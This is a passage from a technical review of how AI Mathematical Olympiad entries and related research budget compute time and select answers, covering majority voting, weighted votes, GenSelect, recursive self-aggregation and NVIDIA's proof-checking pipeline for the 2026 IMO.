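| Fast-Math-R1, the ninth-placed team's model | 66.0% | 63.0% | 51.4% |

Of the three models, Light-R1 performs best under the highest limit and worst under the lowest. A team that relied on ordinary benchmark scores could therefore easily have chosen the wrong model.

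The runner-up in the second round, imagination-research, worked on both the length of solutions and the speed of generating them. Its three members, from Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research, started from DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model. Eight epochs of supervised fine-tuning made the model more accurate but its solutions much longer. The team then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of solutions to make the preferred one more likely. It selected the pairs by correctness, length and how similar the two solutions were, so the training could favour short solutions as well as correct ones.

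The team ran the model with lmdeploy, which started faster and produced more tokens per second than vLLM, a common alternative. They stored the parameters at 4-bit precision and the KV cache at 8-bit. According to Yoshihara, the 8-bit cache made the system about 25% faster than a 16-bit cache did, with no loss of accuracy. Both versions used 4-bit parameters, so the comparison does not show whether those reduced accuracy.

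The entry scored 34 on the public set, the highest of any team, and 31 on the private set. *Deepseek-14b-sft-dpo4* (You, Ning and Lin, 2025) reports 34 and 29 for the 4-bit model, possibly from a different submission. It also warns that the model can repeat itself without reaching an answer, and recommends a temperature of 1.0 to avoid this.

The ninth-placed team used reinforcement learning to shorten its solutions. The reward penalised long correct solutions and short wrong ones, so the model could not raise its reward just by stopping early. It also encouraged the model to put its answer at the end of the reasoning, which let the program stop there and skip the usual written summary. The team's public score was about 25 with DeepSeek's model, 24 after supervised fine-tuning and 29 after reinforcement learning. The scores are noisy, but the model card also reports the largest advantage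 under tight limits. The team did not use Python, and Yoshihara thinks this probably explains the gap to the top entries.

### Dividing the time

The entries used quite different rules to decide how long to spend on each problem:

| Entry | Rule |
|---|---|
| Numina, 2024 | The same number of attempts and rounds of code for every problem |
| NemoSkills, 2025 | 350 seconds, plus up to 210 saved from earlier problems |
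| Ninth-placed team, 2025 | More or less time according to predicted difficulty |
| Nitarach, 2026 | Remaining time divided equally among remaining problems |
| ExampleTestcase, 2026 | Up to 750 seconds, subject to a schedule of cut-off times |

If the first ten problems took 100 seconds each, NemoSkills' program would have saved 2,500 seconds and could spend 560 on the next problem. Nitarach's would divide the saved time among the 40 remaining problems, allowing about 400 seconds for each. NemoSkills' rule is better if the next problem is hard, but it leaves less time than Nitarach's for hard problems near the end.

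The order of problems matters most under ExampleTestcase's rule. The cut-off times in the code let roughly the first eleven problems take the full 750 seconds each. If they all did, later hard problems would get only about 240 seconds each.

The ninth-placed team trained a small language model to estimate how many tokens a correct solution to each problem would take, and adjusted the time for each problem accordingly. A hard problem that looks easy would still get too little time.

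A program also has to divide its time and memory among the attempts at a single problem. gpt-oss-120b is fast for its size because it uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss model card*. But all the parameters have to be in memory, and in Nitarach's system they took up about 75 of the GPU's 80 gigabytes, which left about 5 for the caches of eight attempts. ExampleTestcase's program reduces the number of attempts to four when the cache is more than 80% full and to three when it is more than 90% full. It first stops attempts that have not yet proposed an answer, which may remove slow ones that were on the right track.

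More attempts can lower the score. With gpt-oss-20b, Nitarach's system averaged 31 points with eight attempts per problem but scored 26 in its one run with 32 attempts. Accuracy per attempt fell from 61% to 52%, which Nitarach attributes to each attempt having less time. That may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was also only 54% with three attempts, when each should have had the most time.

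### A closed model with more computing

In March 2025, the AIMO organisers tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's closed o3 model, on the second round's problems without Kaggle's limits. Its score rose from 43 to 46 to 47 out of 50 as the organisers allowed it more computing. Nitarach cites the evaluation as showing that commercial models could solve all 50 with enough computing, while the best open entry on Kaggle scored 34.

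Even at its lowest compute setting, o3-preview beat that entry by nine points, and additional computing raised its score by another four. The nine-point gap reflects both a stronger model and more powerful hardware, so it does not measure how many points the open entries lost to the time limit.

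## Choosing one answer from many attempts

Most entries choose their answer by majority vote, also known as *self-consistency*. The vote uses only each attempt's final answer, so it takes almost no time and works with any model.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose a model solves one problem in 60% of its attempts and another in 30%, and whenever it fails on a problem it gives the same wrong answer. Majority voting then selects the right answer if it appears in at least five of nine independent attempts, or at least 13 of 25.

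| | One attempt | Vote over 9 | Vote over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | 60% | 73% | 85% |
| Harder problem | 30% | 10% | 2% |

Voting makes the more common answer more likely to be chosen, whether it is right or wrong. Here, nine votes lower the average over the two problems from 45% to 42%. As the number of attempts grows, the chance of a correct answer approaches 100% for one problem and 0% for the other. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this limit. Nakago concludes that when the right answer is in the minority, a vote over many attempts does worse than a single guess.

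The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if that is less than half the total. If every failed attempt at the harder problem gave a different number, two right attempts would be enough to win, and nine attempts include at least two right ones 80% of the time. Voting therefore works best on problems where there are many ways to go wrong and no single mistake is especially likely. Random slips rarely lead to the same number when there are 100,000 possible answers, but several attempts can easily guess the same wrong pattern from small cases.

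The gain from extra attempts also shrinks quickly. In *CMU-MATH team’s innovative approach secures 2nd place at the AIMO prize*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested DeepSeek's reinforcement-trained 7B model on a set of contest-like problems. It solved 60.7% of them with one attempt, 70.5% with a vote over 16 attempts and 72.5% with a vote over 64.

### Stopping early

Many problems don't need the full number of attempts, so Nitarach's system stops once four of its eight attempts agree. In the second round, the program from NVIDIA's NemoSkills team also moved on early, for example if the first four or five attempts to finish in a batch of 16 gave the same answer.

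If the attempts produce only two different answers, stopping at four matching answers gives the same result as a vote over seven attempts, because one of the two answers must have reached four by then. On the easier problem above, the right answer would win 71% of the time, after 5.7 attempts on average. A problem that the model solves 95% of the time would take about 4.2 attempts on average.

Because attempts run in parallel, early stopping mainly avoids waiting for the slowest ones, and the attempts that finish first determine the answer. Moshkov and colleagues considered this an advantage because shorter answers tended to be better. But it could reduce accuracy on problems where the shortest line of reasoning leads to a plausible but wrong answer.

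### Weighted votes

A plain vote counts a careful solution and a careless one equally. The Carnegie Mellon team that placed second in 2024 used a weighted vote instead. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, and another, a *reward model*, scored each from 0 to 1. Their entry submitted the answer with the highest total score. If three solutions gave the answer 24 and scored 0.2 each, for a total of 0.6, and one gave 480 and scored 0.9, the entry would submit 480.

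Training a reward model requires both right and wrong solutions to the same problems. The Carnegie Mellon solver almost never failed on its own training problems, and a weak model almost never solved them, so Wu and colleagues blended the parameters of a strong and a weak model in different proportions to make eight models of varying ability. They also collected solutions from earlier stages of their solver's training. The final set had 37,880 solutions to about 7,000 problems, and half of the solutions were correct.

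On the ten public example problems, a plain vote over 32 solutions got two right. On two more, the right answer was among the solutions but lost the vote. The weighted vote got four right, which is promising but based on very few problems. The entry later scored 22 on the private set, while Numina scored 29 with a plain vote. Numina had more than 20 times as many training problems, so the difference in scores is weak evidence about the voting rules.

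A reward model can also make the choice worse. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) tested a 72-billion-parameter reward model on solutions by QwQ-32B. It reached 66.8% accuracy, against 68.4% for a plain majority vote over the same solutions. Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues attribute this to the reward model having been trained on a different kind of solution.

Some third-round entries weighted votes by the model's own confidence, which requires no second model. Nitarach gave each attempt a weight of 1 + 1/(entropy + 0.1). Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over several. An attempt with entropy 0.1 has a weight of 6 and outvotes two attempts with entropy 0.9, which have a weight of 2 each. The only separate test of the weights used another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which solved eight of ten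 problems with or without them. Confidence is an imperfect guide because a model can be sure of a wrong answer.

### Giving the attempts different prompts

Votes add less information when attempts tend to fail together. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two attempts, N attempts are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6. Nitarach tried to lower ρ by varying the prompt between attempts at the same problem. Besides the ordinary prompt, Nitarach used one instructing gpt-oss-120b to start from small cases, one to work backwards from the constraints and one to classify the problem first.

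| Prompts for the eight attempts | Public score |
|---|---|
| 8 ordinary | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| 5 ordinary, 1 of each other kind | 40 |
| 3 ordinary, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each | 38 |
| 8 small cases | 37 |
| 8 backwards | 39 |
| 8 classify | 36 |

The data are too noisy to support Nitarach's conclusion that more variety means a lower score, because each variant ran once and two of the three mixtures beat the ordinary prompt's mean. Four other runs used prompts that told the model to begin with code or with equations. All ten runs average 38.2, which is 1.1 points below the ordinary prompt's mean, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.65. The new prompts may have slightly lowered the score, and there is no sign that any of them reliably helped.

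The choice of model mattered much more. With eight attempts each, gpt-oss-120b scored eight points higher than gpt-oss-20b. When the smaller model made 32 attempts in the same time, its score fell from 31 to 26. Nitarach attributes this to a fall in accuracy per attempt, but the explanation is circular because the accuracy figures aren't measured separately from the scores. The paper derives gpt-oss-120b's 69% accuracy from its score by assuming that all 50 problems are equally hard, and the same calculation reproduces the smaller model's 61% and 52%.

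### An estimate that ignores the votes

According to Nitarach, varied prompts failed because the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated. The evidence is a set of 19 estimates of ρ, each from the votes on one problem, and all 19 are negative. If v of N attempts are right and p̂ = v/N, the formula is:

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

Substituting v/N for p̂ turns the top of the fraction into −v(N − v)/[N²(N − 1)] and the bottom into v(N − v)/N². Everything that depends on v cancels:

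ρ̂ = −1/(N − 1)

With eight attempts, the estimate is −0.143 whether one attempt was right or seven. The published values match the formula exactly: −0.500 for three attempts, −0.250 for five, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen. Nitarach notices that the formula fixes the value when N, the number of attempts, is 3, but it does so for every N. The 19 negative numbers are therefore not evidence about correlation. The score comparisons don't depend on the formula, so this problem doesn't affect them.

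For any one problem, attempts that differ only in their random seed are nearly independent. Across a set of problems, their errors cluster because some problems are much harder for the model than others. If gpt-oss-120b solved every problem in 69% of its attempts, 20 attempts at each would almost certainly produce at least one right answer to each of the 50 problems. The organisers' tests found right answers to only about 45.5.

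### Right answers that lose the vote

The model's pass@20 on the private set is 45.5, with a 95% interval of 43 to 48. Nakago puts it at 47, the score needed for the largest prize, and says no team reached that score because of selection loss.

Nitarach's paper gives the loss from selecting one answer as six points, measured between its best score of 42 and the pass@20 of 45.5, but that difference is 3.5. The gap from the mean score of 39.3 is about six, and the mean is the better baseline because 42 was the luckiest of many runs. Even that comparison is inexact, because the mean comes from public scores with 8 attempts and the pass@20 comes from the private set with 20. Some of the right answers found in 20 attempts would not have appeared in 8.

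Moshkov and colleagues tested the model that won the second round on their set of 256 contest problems, with 16 attempts at each. A vote over the attempts chose the right answer on 69.1% of the problems, but at least one attempt was right on 81.3%. The vote therefore missed about 31 problems that at least one attempt had answered correctly.

The loss is hard to recover because the answers are, in Nakago's phrase, "easy to guess, hard to verify". If a problem asks for the largest possible value, substituting the proposed answer may show that the value is possible, but it doesn't rule out a larger one. A proposed factorisation, by contrast, is easy to check by multiplying the factors.

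### GenSelect

One remedy is to have a model compare the solutions. In *GenSelect*, the program summarizes each solution and puts up to 16 summaries in one prompt. The model groups them by answer, checks for contradictions and errors, and picks the best solution. With 64 solutions, the model picks a winner from each of four groups of 16, then chooses among the four winners. This takes five comparisons in two rounds, whereas comparing solutions in pairs would take 63 in six rounds.

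Toshniwal and colleagues tested several ways to choose among 64 solutions by QwQ-32B, on the same 256 contest problems:

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68.4% |
| QwQ-32B judges each solution separately | 69.1% |
| GenSelect, once | 72.1% |
| GenSelect, eight times, then a vote | 73.4% |
| Perfect selection (pass@64) | 85.2% |

GenSelect recovered 5 of the 17 percentage points that majority voting lost. It did better than having the same model judge each solution separately, which suggests that models find errors more easily when they can compare solutions.

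Selection uses computation that could instead produce more attempts, so the researchers also compared the two uses. With QwQ-32B, 16 solutions and 16 rounds of GenSelect scored 71.9%, while a vote over 32 solutions scored 68.0%. With the stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528, GenSelect scored 87.1% and voting 84.4%. With a quarter of that computation, the stronger model did no better with GenSelect than with voting. GenSelect also takes longer, because it can't start until the solutions are ready.

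NVIDIA's winning 2025 entry did not use GenSelect, although Nitarach lists it among the key innovations behind the entry. Moshkov and colleagues state that the time limit led them to leave it out of both the training and the running of their Kaggle submission. They later reduced the computation it needed by training models to write only a short comparison, which lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. With their final 14-billion-parameter model and Python, GenSelect raised the score on Harvard-MIT problems from 70.9% to 72.4% but did not change the scores on AIME 2024 or 2025.

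Sakana AI's team considered using GenSelect to settle split votes in the third round. Yoshihara saw a possible gain of eight points in one setting, but the team rejected the method because its results varied too much.

### Combining solutions

GenSelect can only return a solution that already exists. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, have the model write new ones from the old:

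1. Generate N solutions to the problem.
2. Draw N random groups of K solutions each.
3. For each group, show the model all K solutions and ask for an improved one.
4. Repeat with the N new solutions for a fixed number of rounds, then pick one at random or take a vote.

A solution with the wrong answer may still contain a useful step that the model can reuse. With N = 16, K = 4 and ten rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 73.2% on AIME 2025 and 47.6% on a 2025 Harvard-MIT contest. Majority voting with the same number of generated solutions scored 68.3% and 35.0%. Over the rounds, the accuracy of a single solution rose towards the group's pass@N, so on mathematics the method seems mostly to spread correct answers that some attempt had already found.

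*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) makes a related argument for choosing one solution rather than combining several. It cites earlier evidence that a solution meant to combine several is often a copy of one of them. Selection is also easier to train, because a team can mark every candidate right or wrong in advance but must check each newly written solution after it is produced.

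Sakana AI's team worked on its own version of recursive self-aggregation and expected a gain of 16.9%. Yoshihara says the team dropped it because the prompts grew too long. The solutions in its training data average 30,000 tokens, so four of that length would total 120,000, nearly twice the maximum length the team used in training.

*BARSA* (Budget-Aware Recursive Self-Aggregation), a third-round entry by Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, applies the method only where it seems worth the time. After each round of aggregation, the program checks how the answers are distributed and estimates how long another round would take, then either accepts the current answer or continues.

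BARSA averaged 40.4 on the public set, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A vote over eight attempts averaged 36.7 and ordinary recursive self-aggregation 37.9, both with a scheduler that adjusted the time per problem. Zhao and colleagues call these results observational because they come from leaderboard submissions, not a controlled experiment. The voting baseline also looks weak, since Nitarach's vote over eight attempts averaged 39.3 on the same problems, only 1.1 points below BARSA. BARSA's low spread between runs may be a more useful result than its higher average, if it holds up.

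Recursive aggregation helped most when the right answer was in the minority or the answers kept shifting. Like voting, it could still fail when most attempts agreed on a convincing wrong answer.

### Selecting a proof

At the real IMO, contestants have to write proofs, and a program can't take a vote on those. Two correct proofs of one statement rarely match, so there is nothing to count. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe a system from NVIDIA that relies on checking instead. It uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters: the public release, one with extra supervised fine-tuning on proofs and one with extra reinforcement learning. For each problem, the system works as follows:

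1. The three versions write 384 proofs between them, using eight different prompts.
2. The two specially trained versions judge every proof eight times each. They give it 0, 0.5 or 1 and explain what is wrong.
3. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are 1.
4. If it accepts none, it takes up to 16 of the best proofs, and the three versions write 192 revisions in response to the criticisms. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a proof passes, for at most eight rounds in total.
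5. All three versions grade the finalists from 0 to 7, and the system submits the proof with the highest average.

At the 2026 IMO the system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The run took about 4,800 GPU-hours for six problems. It used roughly 8,000 times as much GPU time per problem as Kaggle allowed in the third round, and its GPUs were newer.

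Requiring 16 perfect judgments is deliberately strict. Moshkov and colleagues tested the rule on 300 proofs, mostly difficult cases, using a jury of three other companies' models to decide which were correct. The rule rejected 81% of the correct proofs and accepted 1% of the incorrect ones. Requiring only 14 of the 16 judgments to be perfect reduced wrongful rejections to 59% of correct proofs but raised wrongful acceptances to 17% of incorrect ones. A wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or still submit it at the end, but the search stops once the system accepts a proof, even an incorrect one.

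Using proofs from two versions of the model helped this system more than generating extra proofs from one. On 30 test problems worth 210 points, the system scored 135 with 128 first-round proofs per problem from the reinforcement-trained version. Doubling the number of those proofs raised the score to 139. Adding 64 proofs from the fine-tuned version instead, for about the same number of tokens, raised it to 159. A checker can pick out one good proof even from a version that rarely succeeds.

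Checking fails when the judges share a mistake. At the end of the IMO, the system estimated its score at about 32, and the jury of outside models that graded the proofs afterwards gave nearly the same estimate. Both had given too much credit on the two problems where the official graders awarded one point. In the audit, the jury gave zero to one of the 25 proofs the system accepted. That proof depends on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer, but all three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks in all 24 judgments.
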